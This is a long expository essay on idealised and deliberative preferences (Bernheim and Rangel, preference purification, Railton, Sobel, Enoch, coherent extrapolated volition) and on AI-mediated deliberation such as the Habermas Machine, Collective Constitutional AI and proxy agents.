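A customer who takes cake from one display and fruit from the other has chosen each when both were available, so the rule ranks neither above the other. But if the customer never takes a stale sandwich when there is cake or fruit, the rule ranks both above the sandwich.

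The rule can also narrow a value to a range without giving an exact figure. In a 1990 experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, students who already had a coffee mug typically wanted $7.12 to give it up, while students choosing between a mug and money typically valued the mug at $3.12. If one person gave both answers, the rule would rank the mug above $3 and below $8, but would not rank it against $5.

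The rankings never form a cycle, however erratic the person is. Suppose cake ranked above fruit, fruit above yoghurt, and yoghurt above cake. A customer offered all three could not take the fruit because of the cake, the yoghurt because of the fruit, or the cake because of the yoghurt. But customers do take something, so the cycle can't exist. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no rule can rank more pairs of options without sometimes overruling a choice.

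To judge between cake and fruit, the director would have to disregard the choices people make at one of the displays. Bernheim and Rangel allow this if other evidence shows that people misunderstood their options. In their example, someone picks one option after hearing a description and a different option after a partly written one. If the room was dark, or a brain scan shows damage to the person's visual system, the choice made after the spoken description is the better guide. Bernheim and Rangel define a mistake as a choice made in a suspect situation that conflicts with choices made in situations that are not suspect.

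If a pillar hides the fruit whenever the cake comes first, the director can ignore choices made from that display and count fruit as better. It is harder to correct the choices of customers who see both and take whichever they reach first, because they already know what is on offer.

The director could ask customers which display they would rather choose from. Bernheim and Rangel don't think this would settle the matter, because the answer is another choice, also made under particular conditions. Someone would have to explain why it should count for more than the choices at the counter, perhaps by asking for a choice about that choice, and this could go on without end. They would rather accept that the ranking has gaps.

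### The inner rational agent

Many economists want to fill those gaps. They assume that the customer has a stable preference between cake and fruit, hidden by errors of attention or willpower, and they try to reconstruct it. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that this method treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped in a faulty psychological shell. The inner agent already knows how cake compares with fruit.

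They test the idea on an ordinary customer called Joe, who takes whichever food is more prominent. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, but who otherwise feels exactly as Joe does. If Sunstein and Thaler are right, SuperReasoner's choice reveals what Joe really wants.

SuperReasoner knows how much he would enjoy the cake and what it would do to his health. To choose on that basis, he needs a way to weigh enjoyment against health, and Infante and colleagues know of no argument that reasoning alone must give him one. If it doesn't, he is still drawn to the more prominent food and makes no error by taking it, so the director gets the same two answers from him as she got from Joe.

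Psychology doesn't supply the missing preference either. A prominent display draws Joe's attention to the taste of the cake, and he gives more weight to whatever he attends to. That explains his choice, and calling one distribution of attention correct would add nothing to the explanation. Infante and colleagues also borrow Kahneman's point that rational choices need a psychological explanation as much as irrational ones do, so an economist can't assume that removing the errors leaves rational choice.

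They don't claim that every correction is illegitimate. When several companies sell the same electricity under complicated tariffs, customers often fail to pick the cheapest, and it is reasonable to call this a mistake because people want to pay less for the same thing. Prices rank the tariffs independently of anyone's judgement, but there is no such ranking for cake and fruit.

### Savage corrects himself

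The statistician Leonard Savage once corrected one of his own preferences. The French economist Maurice Allais had asked him to choose between Gambles 1 and 2, and then between Gambles 3 and 4. The table shows the version in Savage's 1954 book, where he assigns the prizes to a hundred lottery tickets.

| Ticket drawn | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 | Gamble 3 | Gamble 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 | $0 |
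| 2–11 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 |
| 12–100 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $0 |

Like many people, Savage chose Gamble 1 over Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 over Gamble 3. But within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble he picks, so he thought they should make no difference. On the other eleven tickets, Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 to Gamble 4. By his own theory of rational choice, anyone who prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 should also prefer Gamble 3 to Gamble 4.

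Savage then asked himself whether he would give up a guaranteed $500,000 for a ten-in-eleven chance of $2,500,000. He decided he wouldn't, switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, and felt he had corrected an error.

Savage corrected his own preferences and was happy with the result, so this looks like idealisation at its best. Infante and colleagues reply that he would have been just as consistent if he had kept Gamble 4 and switched from 1 to 2. His theory required him to change one of the two preferences, but he chose which one based on his feelings about a third choice. Someone who rejects the theory could keep both original preferences.

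In 2001, Han Bleichrodt and two colleagues proposed making such corrections by formula. Suppose a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once gave inconsistent answers to a survey about risky treatments. The doctor fits a model to those answers in which people give probabilities the wrong weight and feel losses too strongly. The doctor then sets the weights to the true probabilities, removes the extra sensitivity to losses, and calculates what the patient would have chosen. This is much like putting a named bias into the planner and working backwards.

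Infante and colleagues object that the patient probably never got the probabilities wrong. People who have just read that a chance is 1% will say it is 1% if asked. They only choose as if they believed something else, and the formula counts this as an error of belief.

They would still let the doctor use the formula as a form of regularisation, which means tidying inconsistent data to fit a model needed for a decision. A researcher mapping unemployment has to give each person one home address, even if some people have two, and doesn't claim to have discovered where those people really live. A developer who fits a single score to inconsistent ratings could likewise describe the reward model as a practical simplification, but would then have no grounds for calling the ratings that don't fit distorted.

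### Whether Joe's regret settles it

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose earlier book had endorsed the method, replied to the critique in *On the Econ within* (2016). He divides it into three complaints, all of which he questions: that psychology gives no basis for purified preferences, that there is little evidence about them, and that policy should make choosing easier instead of trying to satisfy them.

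According to '*On the Econ within*' (2016), the reply by Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, Hausman thinks we can tell what Joe wants without imagining anyone inside him. Joe cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his sugar binges, so Hausman concludes that health and appearance matter more to Joe than sweets do.

In their reply, Infante and colleagues ask when Joe feels the regret. When he looks at his waistline in the mirror and isn't hungry, he wishes he had taken the fruit. But if he had come to the cafeteria with too little money for cake, he might have regretted that while he was there. Joe thinks both health and small pleasures matter, and he weighs them differently in the two places. Asking him in which place he is his true self doesn't help, because his answer may also depend on where he is.

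Hausman has the stronger argument if Joe's regret persists, and Infante and colleagues do if it comes and goes with his appetite. If Joe wishes he could stop eating cake while he is eating it, and still wishes it the next day, we learn a good deal about what he wants. Observers could find out whether the regret persists by asking him at different times of day, but they would still need a reason to give the steadier wish more authority.

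Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether the person's attitudes fit together. Beck argues that structural rationality lets us make sense of a purified preference without an inner agent. An economist could, for instance, compare Savage's preferences with a consistent set without supposing that anyone inside him already held that set. This answers the psychological complaint, but it doesn't settle which consistent set to use, since more than one was available to Savage in his gambles.

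Collins's *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* quotes a passage in which Robert Sugden cites Sunstein's view that it is "psychologically fine" to think people have prior preferences that bias or ignorance stops them from satisfying. Sugden disagrees. Sunstein has since written that he has never used the term "latent preferences" and has no idea what it means. He doesn't need the term for electricity tariffs, since people can say that they want to pay less. But the cafeteria customers seem to have made two judgements, and "as judged by themselves" doesn't specify which one counts.

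### The philosophers' versions

Philosophers developed idealised preferences for a different purpose, which was to say what is good for a person without appealing to a list of goods or to what the person currently wants.

In 1977, the economist John Harsanyi distinguished a person's manifest preferences from their true preferences. Manifest preferences show in behaviour and may rest on false beliefs, careless thinking or strong emotion. True preferences are those the person would have with all the relevant facts, the most careful reasoning, and a state of mind suited to choosing rationally. Harsanyi, a utilitarian, wanted society to satisfy true preferences, but he excluded those that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice, because a person might know all the facts and still enjoy hurting people. His theory of what society should do therefore needed a moral standard as well as an idealised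 person's preferences.

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt counted a desire as rational if it would survive a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person undergoing it repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible, at the times when they could make a difference. For example, a woman who has avoided dogs since one bit her as a child might lose the aversion after thinking often enough about how rarely dogs bite. Nobody may praise her, threaten her or tell her what she ought to want, because Brandt wanted only facts and logic to influence her desires.

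If no amount of thinking removes the aversion, it counts as rational too. Brandt accepted this, since facts and logic have by then had all the influence they can. David Velleman pointed out a further difficulty in 1988. People can represent the same facts in many ways. Joe might watch a film about blocked arteries every morning, or he might read a loving description of the cake. He would learn something true about the cake from either. The instruction to be vivid doesn't settle which he should do, and his desire for cake might survive one but not the other.

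Peter Railton avoids some of these problems by treating the idealised self as an adviser. What a fully informed person wants for themselves is often wrong for someone less informed. If you are lost, your fully informed self would have no use for a map, but would want you to have one. So Railton asks what you would want your actual self to want if you had complete and vivid knowledge of yourself and your situation and made no errors of reasoning.

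In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) illustrates this with a traveller, Lonnie, who feels ill in a foreign country and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but doesn't know it. Milk is hard to digest and would make him feel worse, while water would make him feel better. An informed Lonnie would therefore want the actual Lonnie to drink water. The blog post *Peter Railton's Naturalistic Reductionism* (2016) stresses that these facts hold whatever Lonnie believes or wants.

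Lonnie can also discover what is good for him without an adviser. On later trips he happens to drink mineral water or a local lime soda and feels better, or drinks milk and feels worse. Eventually he wants clear drinks whenever he feels unwell in this way, perhaps without ever learning about dehydration. Railton takes this as evidence that a person's real interests can shape their wants through experience.

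This kind of learning works well for thirst because the effects are quick and Lonnie feels them himself. It is less suited to flattery, because the pleasure comes at once, while any harm may come weeks later or to someone else, such as the person waiting for an apology.

Lonnie is a persuasive example because he and his adviser both want him to feel better and disagree only about which drink will do it. He would probably thank anyone who told him about the dehydration. Joe's informed adviser has no such fact to tell him, because Joe already knows about the calories.

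### Too many lives to compare

Choosing a drink takes little information, but these theories also apply to careers, marriages and whole lives. Rosati (1995) calls the theories "Ideal Advisor" views and says they appeal because someone who knew what each possible life would be like could rank lives that seem impossible to compare. *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel 1994) argues that such an adviser is unworkable.

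To know what a life is like, the adviser needs more than a written report. People who have never had children can read a great deal about parenthood without learning how it would feel to them. But even an adviser who experiences the lives can miss what one of them is like. Sobel considers someone growing up Amish who doesn't know what other lives the wider society offers. Not knowing is part of what that life is like, so an adviser who has already been a jazz musician and a surgeon can't experience it as that person does.

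The adviser could forget each life before starting the next, and remember them all at the end. Then one person has to judge memories from people with very different tastes, such as the devout farmer who thought the musician's life was empty and the musician who thought the farmer's was narrow. Sobel argues that the limits these theories remove help make us capable of valuing things as we do. Without them, the adviser may not care about anything in the way the actual person does. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's passage on these limits in making a broader comparison with imaginary contracts.

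Rosati raises a related worry about character. A timid person and a bold one notice different things about the same risky career. The adviser may need to be timid to understand how frightening the career is and bold to understand how exciting it is, but must still have some character when making the final comparison. If that character is unlike the actual person's, that person can reasonably ask why they should take the advice.

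The order in which the adviser learns things may also matter. A person may find finance shallow after a year in a monastery, or find the monastery dull if a year in finance comes first. Ten lives can be experienced in more than 3.6 million orders. If different orders produce different advice, there is no single fully informed self to consult, and a theorist who chooses an order partly determines the advice.

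Defenders can accept much of this and keep their view. They can say that when some informed versions of a person recommend one life and some recommend another, neither life is better. They can also require less information. A person deciding between two jobs may need to know about the hours, the boss and the chance of promotion, but not about the priesthood, and Lonnie only needs to know about dehydration.

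These replies save the theory by reducing the number of questions it can answer. On the revised theory, one life is better than another only if every suitable version of the person would agree, which resembles Bernheim and Rangel's rule applied to informed selves instead of displays. This would probably rule out drinking antifreeze for most people, but it might give very little guidance on whether to become a farmer or a musician, the kind of choice people would most like help with.

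### Why idealise at all

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asks why we should idealise a person's reactions, which he compares to a watch. We check that a watch has a working battery because we want it to match the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, the watch couldn't be wrong, and we would have no reason to care about the battery.

Suppose Joe wants cake but would not want it if he were fully informed. If cake is bad for him whatever he wants, there is a good reason to inform him, because his wants may then match his interests better. But then his interests are the standard, and his idealised preference is only evidence of them. If instead something is good for Joe because he wants it, it is unclear why his present wants should count for less than those he would have with more information.

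A theorist could avoid Enoch's criticism by adopting a list of goods that doesn't depend on what people want, as Nussbaum does. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, explains why many people would rather not. They like the idea that a person's good depends on something in that person, and if someone's good had nothing to do with their motivations, that person might see no reason to care about it. The theories Enoch criticises are meant to keep this connection while still allowing people to be mistaken about what is good for them.

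Sobel, who had attacked these theories in 1994, later defended idealisation against Enoch. He argues, much as Hume did about the fruit, that people want things for what they think those things are like. The milk in front of Lonnie isn't the drink he imagines, so giving him information connects his want to the actual options. That is a reason to inform him even if only his wants make a drink good for him.

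Other philosophers compare values with colours. Perhaps a tomato is red only because of how it looks to people, but we still judge its colour in daylight and not under a green lamp. So a property can depend on our reactions and still need suitable conditions to be judged well. It is less clear that there are such conditions for choosing between cake and fruit.

Enoch replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* that Sobel had not solved the problem. Sobel's defence seems right about Lonnie's false belief, and it covers the user who mistakes flattery for an honest assessment. It gives much less support to the other conditions in these theories. Joe has an accurate idea of the cake, so the defence doesn't explain why his wants would count for more if he had complete self-control.

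### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes that an advanced AI should act on an idealised preference of humanity as a whole, which he calls coherent extrapolated volition. He begins with a simple case. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this and gives Fred box A has not given him what he wanted.

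The proposal goes far beyond Fred's case. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the definition in full. The table lists the definition's clauses on the left and the decisions each seems to leave open on the right.

| Clause | What it adds | What someone still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| "knew more" | True beliefs | Which facts, in what order, and how vividly |
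| "thought faster" | More thinking before a decision | When to stop |
| "were more the people we wished we were" | A character closer to the person's own ideals | Which ideals count when a person has several |
| "had grown up farther together" | Shared experience and influence | Who is included, and who influences whom |
| "converges rather than diverges" | A limit to wishes on which the predictions agree | How much agreement is enough |
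| "cohere rather than interfere" | A limit to wishes that fit with other people's | How much one person's objection weighs |
| "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" | People's own views about the method | Whether to ask people before or after the changes |

The clauses about convergence and coherence are the main difference from Railton's adviser. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* describes an AI that predicts what an idealised version of each person would want, then looks for desires on which these versions converge. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to require strong agreement before acting, rather than add up everyone's wishes and follow the total. Strong disagreement could prevent an action, and he thought it should be easier to block one than to demand one.

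This gives some protection to minorities, which ordinary averaging does not. It also means that the AI may have little to do if people's idealised wishes differ. Perhaps everyone would agree to cure malaria, but people who disagree about religion might move closer together as they learned more, or they might become more sophisticated without changing their views. Nobody knows which would happen, and the proposal depends heavily on the answer.

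*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer, who wants to hunt well and become chief, with a computer scientist, who wonders how a huge mathematical simulation will end. The contrast suggests that learning can give people wants they never had. If we taught the hunter-gatherer enough to share the computer scientist's interest, the new interest would be genuine, but it would be odd to say he had wanted to know about the simulation all along. A different education might have given him a different interest, such as composing music.

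Another post on the same forum, *Against utilitarianism*, examines Sobel's paper with Yudkowsky's proposal in mind and quotes Enoch, but leaves open whether Enoch's objection matters here. Enoch's objection probably matters less here than it does for Railton, because Yudkowsky doesn't need to claim that idealised wishes make anything good. He can defend the procedure as a precaution, since a very powerful machine that acts on people's mistakes could do irreversible damage. Sobel's objection still applies, because the machine has to predict a specific person, with a particular character and history.

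### What became of the proposal

Yudkowsky treated the text as provisional. It opens with a joke that it should stay current until late June 2004, then notes that it did so for only two days but was still roughly right. That June, in the mailing-list post *Re: Collective Volition: Wanting vs Doing*, he corrected a reader who thought the AI would consult the volition as data. He explained that the AI would instead define itself as an approximation to what people collectively want, so it would treat its designers' first attempt as something to improve on.

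In a later post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky described combining the states of mind that all of humanity might reach through reflection, and replacing the AI's code with whatever had the most coherent support among them. He insisted that the programmers should not impose their own values, and added that his most painful memories are of people who thought they knew better than he did and tried to act on his behalf. A commenter complained that he had marked the 2004 document as slightly obsolete and had said nothing about progress since.

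By 2022, Yudkowsky had given up on coherent extrapolated volition as the goal for a first general AI. He wrote in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* that it was far too complicated to get right on the first try. His objection was about what engineers could achieve, so it leaves open whether the idea describes the right goal for a later system.

A few people have tried to make the idea more precise. In 2012 Paul Christiano sketched a mathematical definition in which a simulated person, with enormous computing power and as much time as they need, works out what an AI should value. June Ku published a more detailed specification in 2019, including code meant to derive a person's idealised values from a model of their brain. Both definitions require far more computing power than anyone has, so neither has yielded a result to compare with what real people want.

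Approximating only part of the ideal is more practical. Raters could rate a chatbot's replies again after learning how it produced them, which would meet a small part of the condition "knew more". No comparable experiment exists for "were more the people we wished we were". A language model could easily write a speech for someone's idealised self, but the speech would show what the model predicts, and nobody could check that prediction because the idealised self doesn't exist.

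### The standard inside the conditions

Idealisation works best as a standard when the person already has a definite aim and lacks only a fact or a step of reasoning. Lonnie wants to feel better, Fred wants the diamond, and electricity customers want to pay less. In each case, a critic can say what went wrong and expect the person to agree.

In the cafeteria example, what the idealised Joe would choose depends on how the ideal conditions are defined. Suppose the director asks what Joe would eat with complete self-control. If self-control means sticking to his diet, the idealised Joe takes the fruit by definition. If it means acting on his considered view that small pleasures matter, he may take the cake. The director has to choose a meaning before she can work out what the idealised Joe would eat, and this choice is a normative assumption like those that Armstrong and Mindermann showed can't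 be inferred from behaviour.

Yudkowsky's last clause would let people decide how their wishes are extrapolated. But people may disagree about that too, or change their minds as they learn more. If the AI follows their present views about the method, it relies on the uninformed judgement it was supposed to improve on. If it follows their idealised views, it first needs a method for finding them. Bernheim and Rangel met the same regress when they considered asking people which of their choices should count.

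Moving the standard into the conditions still has some value. It is hard to argue with a developer who says "users don't really want this", but somebody can test the claim that users wouldn't want it if they knew the figures were wrong. The developer can also vary the conditions. If users would reject a reply whether they were better informed, less rushed or in a different mood, it doesn't matter much which condition is the right one. If their verdict depends on the condition, the developer should report that instead of a single underlying preference.

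The user who wanted encouragement already knew the business plan's costs, so no missing fact explains their rating. The developer might then ask what a more confident person would have wanted. That person might well prefer criticism, but the user may not wish to become that person, and has to deal with the bank tomorrow without that extra confidence.

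## What people hold after discussion: the Habermas Machine and deliberative models

Deliberative preferences are the views people hold after a discussion. Researchers can collect them by asking real people, whereas they cannot ask a user's fully informed self. There is good reason to think these views are better than the ones people held beforehand, because a fair discussion brings up facts and objections that people had missed. They also avoid part of Habermas's complaint against critics, because the people concerned correct their own views.

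Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, an AI system that mediates between people who disagree about politics. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

### From private opinions to a group statement

Suppose five people are considering whether to lower the voting age to 16.

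1. Each person privately writes a short opinion, about 65 words on average.
2. A language model reads the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each person would rank the candidates.
4. The system counts the predicted rankings as votes and keeps the winner. It repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several statements.
5. The participants rank these statements themselves, and each writes a private critique of the winner.
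6. The system uses the critiques to write new statements in the same way. The participants rank those too, then choose between the first winner and the revised one.

This takes about 15 minutes per question. The participants never talk to each other, though they know that an algorithm writes the statements.

The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares the candidate statements in pairs. Say statement A would lower the voting age now, B would lower it for local elections first, and C would keep it at 18. Two people rank them A, B, C, two rank them C, B, A, and the fifth ranks them B, A, C. Only one person puts B first, but B beats A by three votes to two and beats C by the same margin, so B wins.

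### A preference learner inside the mediator

The second model is a reward model. Tessler and colleagues converted participants' rankings into pairwise comparisons and fitted the Bradley–Terry formula to them, as chatbot developers do. The model also takes each person's opinion as input, so it can score the same statement differently for different people. They also trained it on participants' ratings of how well each statement was argued, whether or not the participants agreed with it.

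The question of a standard therefore comes up again inside the system. The model counts a statement as good for someone if that person would rank it highly. People may rank a statement highly because it expresses their view, because it is too vague to object to, or because it is better written than their own opinion, and the rankings don't show which reason applies. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, an essay about the Machine, optimising for endorsement in much larger groups might produce bland statements with little content.

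The predictions can also be wrong. If the fifth person in the example actually ranks the statements A, B, C, then A should have won. Participants' votes can correct some of these mistakes, but nobody can vote for a statement the system has already discarded. The essay notes that language models may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, which would be bias rather than noise. One remedy it proposes is to let participants see and correct the predictions.

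### How the statements compared with human ones

To compare the Machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. The mediators received training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the Machine's statement 56% of the time.

This lead over amateurs is modest. The AI's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. A separate group of 155 raters found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but did not rate them significantly differently on how fairly they summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority view.

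There is better evidence that the Machine responds to what people write. In the three main experiments, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one 64–68% of the time. This might only be because they had put more work into the revised one, so Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment in which everyone wrote critiques but only some of the new statements took them into account. Participants ranked the statements that did so higher.

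### How people's views changed

Participants also rated their position on each question before and after the session. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the percentage of a group on one side minus the percentage on the other, so a group split four to one scores 60 and a unanimous group scores 100. The average score rose by about 8 points. In the first main experiment, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

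Agreement didn't change among 372 people who only read and rated each other's opinions. But they couldn't reply to one another, so the experiment doesn't show whether the Machine does better than an ordinary conversation. Views also seemed to converge when a human mediator's statement won, which suggests that private mediation matters more than having an AI do it.

Participants said they had moved closer to the group in 30% of rounds and had not changed their view in 60%. Yet in two-thirds of rounds they chose the final group statement, rather than their original opinion, as the best expression of what they now thought. In at least a quarter of rounds, then, people reported no change of view and still preferred the group statement. Perhaps the opinion they had written in five minutes was a poor record of what they thought, or perhaps they chose the group statement because it was better written.

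To study how minority opinions were treated, the researchers used a language model to place each text on a scale from "agree" to "disagree". People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. The critiques therefore gave dissenters more influence over the text than their share of the group.

Views still moved towards the majority more often than away from it. When a group disagreed at the start, the majority grew in 29–32% of rounds and the minority in 20–26%. Groups that saw more statements leaning towards the majority did not move towards it significantly more, which is some evidence that repetition did not wear people down. But a dissenter may need only one statement to realise that the others disagree. The agreement score rises from 60 to 100 whether the last dissenter was persuaded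 or gave up.

Tessler and colleagues then ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to resemble the UK population. Small groups discussed the same nine questions over three weekly one-hour sessions. The table shows some of the results.

| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country | 39% | 51% |
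| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strong for the first two changes and weaker for the others. Opinions on Brexit did not move. When separate groups move in the same direction, pressure within one group is a less likely explanation. But all the groups had the same mediator, which could have moved them all if it favoured one side.

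The researchers found no significant link between statements that leaned towards a proposal and people coming to support it. But the estimated link was positive, and the margin of error doesn't rule out a modest effect. The test also measured only which side a statement favoured, so it could have missed a statement that presented both sides but made one sound more reasonable.

### What would count as an improvement

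The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling, an older way to measure views after discussion. Organisers survey a representative sample of the public, give participants balanced briefing materials, let them discuss the issues in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. Citing Fishkin's research, Zaghouani (2026) reports in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* that about 70% of participants change their views when they believe their voice matters.

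A single deliberative poll can change opinions substantially. For America in One Room, Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend in 2019. Among Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to enter legally fell from about 80% to 40%. Among Democrats, support for giving every newborn a government savings bond fell from about 60% to 20%. A comparison group took the surveys without attending, which helped rule out the news as an explanation.

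Members of both parties moved away from proposals associated with their own side, so party loyalty can't explain the changes. Participants might still have wanted to seem reasonable to the strangers at their table. A change of view is evidence of better judgement only if there is some reason to think that information and argument in the discussion caused it.

Researchers could test whether people changed their minds because they learned something. If so, those who learned the most facts should usually have changed the most. The new view should last for months, and people should give the same answer in private. Groups that began with opposite majorities should move in the same direction, whereas conformity to each group's majority would push them apart. The result should also depend little on who spoke most or had the highest status.

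The best test may be to ask people why they changed their minds and then check the reason. If a participant now supports fewer prison sentences because someone in the group wrongly said that prison doubles reoffending, the change rests on a false belief. The Habermas Machine does no fact-checking, and the online assembly left out the expert evidence that citizens' assemblies usually hear. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions can lead to an ill-informed statement.

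None of these signs applies easily to a change in values. Someone may learn no new facts but care more about asylum seekers after hearing from one. Some people may call this an improvement and others an effect of emotion, and a second survey will not show who is right.

### Whether the Machine deserves its name

Tessler and colleagues say they chose the name because Habermas proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. The Machine meets some of those conditions. Every vote counts equally, and participants gain nothing from rank or a loud voice because nobody sees who wrote what. But participants can't question each other or ask for reasons. They also can't raise a new subject, since the researchers used a language model to generate the questions and removed unsuitable ones.

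In a 2025 article in *Ethics and Information Technology*, Alessandro Volpe welcomes AI that supports deliberation but doubts that AI that generates consensus does so. According to Zaghouani, Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation as Habermas understood it, because Habermas saw consensus as a precondition of the kind of discourse that should guide deliberation and did not want discussion to be organised around reaching it.

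Suppose two accountants are arguing about a company's profits. Each assumes that good enough reasons could convince the other, or there would be no point in arguing. A chairman who wants them both to sign a statement quickly might find wording they can accept, such as "profits were satisfactory", but they still wouldn't know what the profits were.

The objection matters for preference learning because the system searches through 16 wordings for the one most likely to win agreement, so high endorsement is partly a result of the search. Participants can still reject the statement, so their endorsement is some evidence that they have settled the dispute. It is weaker evidence than agreement reached through free argument, which gives some reason to think the conclusion is sound.

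Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), argues that the Machine's design overrates agreement, confines politics to private writing, and leaves people only to produce opinions and rate statements. He also questions the claim that the Machine avoids a human mediator's bias. A model that accurately reproduces existing inequalities is unbiased if bias means inaccurate prediction, but it may be biased if bias means any tendency that is bad for society. Calling a mediator neutral therefore also requires a standard.

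Palomo Hernández adds that Google benefits when AI seems good for democracy. That is a reason to check its research carefully.

Tessler and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They wrote that a group statement can describe a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as the outcome of a fair process without fully sharing the view it expresses. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* develops this reply by defining common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing it deeply. A useful statement might just describe the group as agreeing on one point and disagreeing on another.

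This is a good defence of the Machine as a mediator, but it implies that the Machine is less useful for finding out what people really want. If someone can endorse a statement without believing it, their endorsement does not reveal their underlying preference. A developer who trained a chatbot on such statements would be training it on terms people were prepared to accept.

Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised a different concern in a letter to *Science*. According to MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025)*, they suggest that people may trust the system because they misunderstand design choices, such as how it ranks statements, and so think it is more objective than it is. Researchers could explain the design to them and ask for a second rating, as with users who took flattery for impartial advice.

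Zaghouani proposes letting participants challenge the statement. The system would link each clause to the contributions behind it, and test the link by rewriting the statement without one person's contribution to see what changed. Participants could then object that a clause misrepresented them. Zaghouani has not tested the proposal, but it would give participants some of the right to answer back that Habermas demanded for people whose views a critic interprets.

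### Training a chatbot on public input

"Collective Constitutional AI" (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project used public opinion to train a chatbot. About 1,000 Americans proposed rules for an AI's behaviour and voted on each other's proposals, producing 1,127 statements and more than 38,000 votes. The researchers turned widely supported statements into a constitution, a list of principles that a model uses during training to judge its own answers. They then compared the resulting model with one trained on a constitution that Anthropic had written.

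The votes took place on Polis, a website where people can agree with a statement, disagree or pass, but can't reply. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, explain that Polis groups people with similar voting records and can then pick out statements that are popular in every group. They illustrate this general approach with two statements, one supported by 80% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans, the other by 30% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans. If the parties are the same size, the first is more popular overall, by 45% to 32.5%. A rule that selects for common ground still ranks the second higher, because its lowest support in either party is 30%, compared with 10% for the first.

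Either rule could be reasonable, but the votes don't determine which one to use. The researchers who wrote the constitution had to choose a rule, decide which statements were duplicates, and word the principles.

About half of the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public model showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes covering nine categories, such as age and disability. This is encouraging, but the test's designers set the standard for bias, not the people who wrote the rules. The experiment shows that a company can train a working model on rules from the public. Since participants voted without discussion, it doesn't show what they would have wanted after hearing one another's reasons.

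### AI agents that stand in for people

Few people have time to join every debate that affects them. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that join discussions on a person's behalf. Each agent interviews the person, then exchanges messages with other people's agents while another AI drafts a policy.

Anthis and colleagues first used simulated people. In 1,000 discussions about how to govern large groups of AI agents, the participants agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. Real people would probably have taken longer. To create disagreement, the researchers changed the topic to how to divide a budget among four priorities.

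An agent's influence score measures how close the final budget came to what its person wanted. The score is 100 minus half the sum of the absolute differences between the two budgets' percentages. If someone wanted to divide the money 40/30/20/10 and the group chose 25/25/25/25, the differences add up to 40 and the score is 80.

In 5,947 simulated discussions, agents had more influence if they were instructed to write longer messages, be less cooperative or ask for specific numbers. They also had more influence if they spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 rather than one of the other four models. Instructing an agent to rely on structured logic instead of personal stories had no significant effect. That instruction doesn't guarantee a better argument, but it is troubling that length and stubbornness made a difference when logic didn't, because only the better argument should count in Habermas's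 ideal discussion.

Anthis and colleagues then asked 746 Americans to try three methods: joining a discussion with four AI agents, sending an agent to speak for them, and giving their views to a single AI that wrote the budget alone. Average satisfaction out of 10 was 7.6 for joining the discussion, 6.9 for sending an agent, and 6.1 for the single AI. The paper reports that sending an agent closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and taking part in person. That figure comes from a separate questionnaire, and on the 10-point scale it is only about half. People rated joining the discussion and sending an agent about equally fair.

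Even the direct discussion included only one human, so these results provide little evidence about how agents compare with a meeting of real people. Participants were evenly divided over which of those two they would prefer. About 80% were at least moderately worried that people could manipulate the process.

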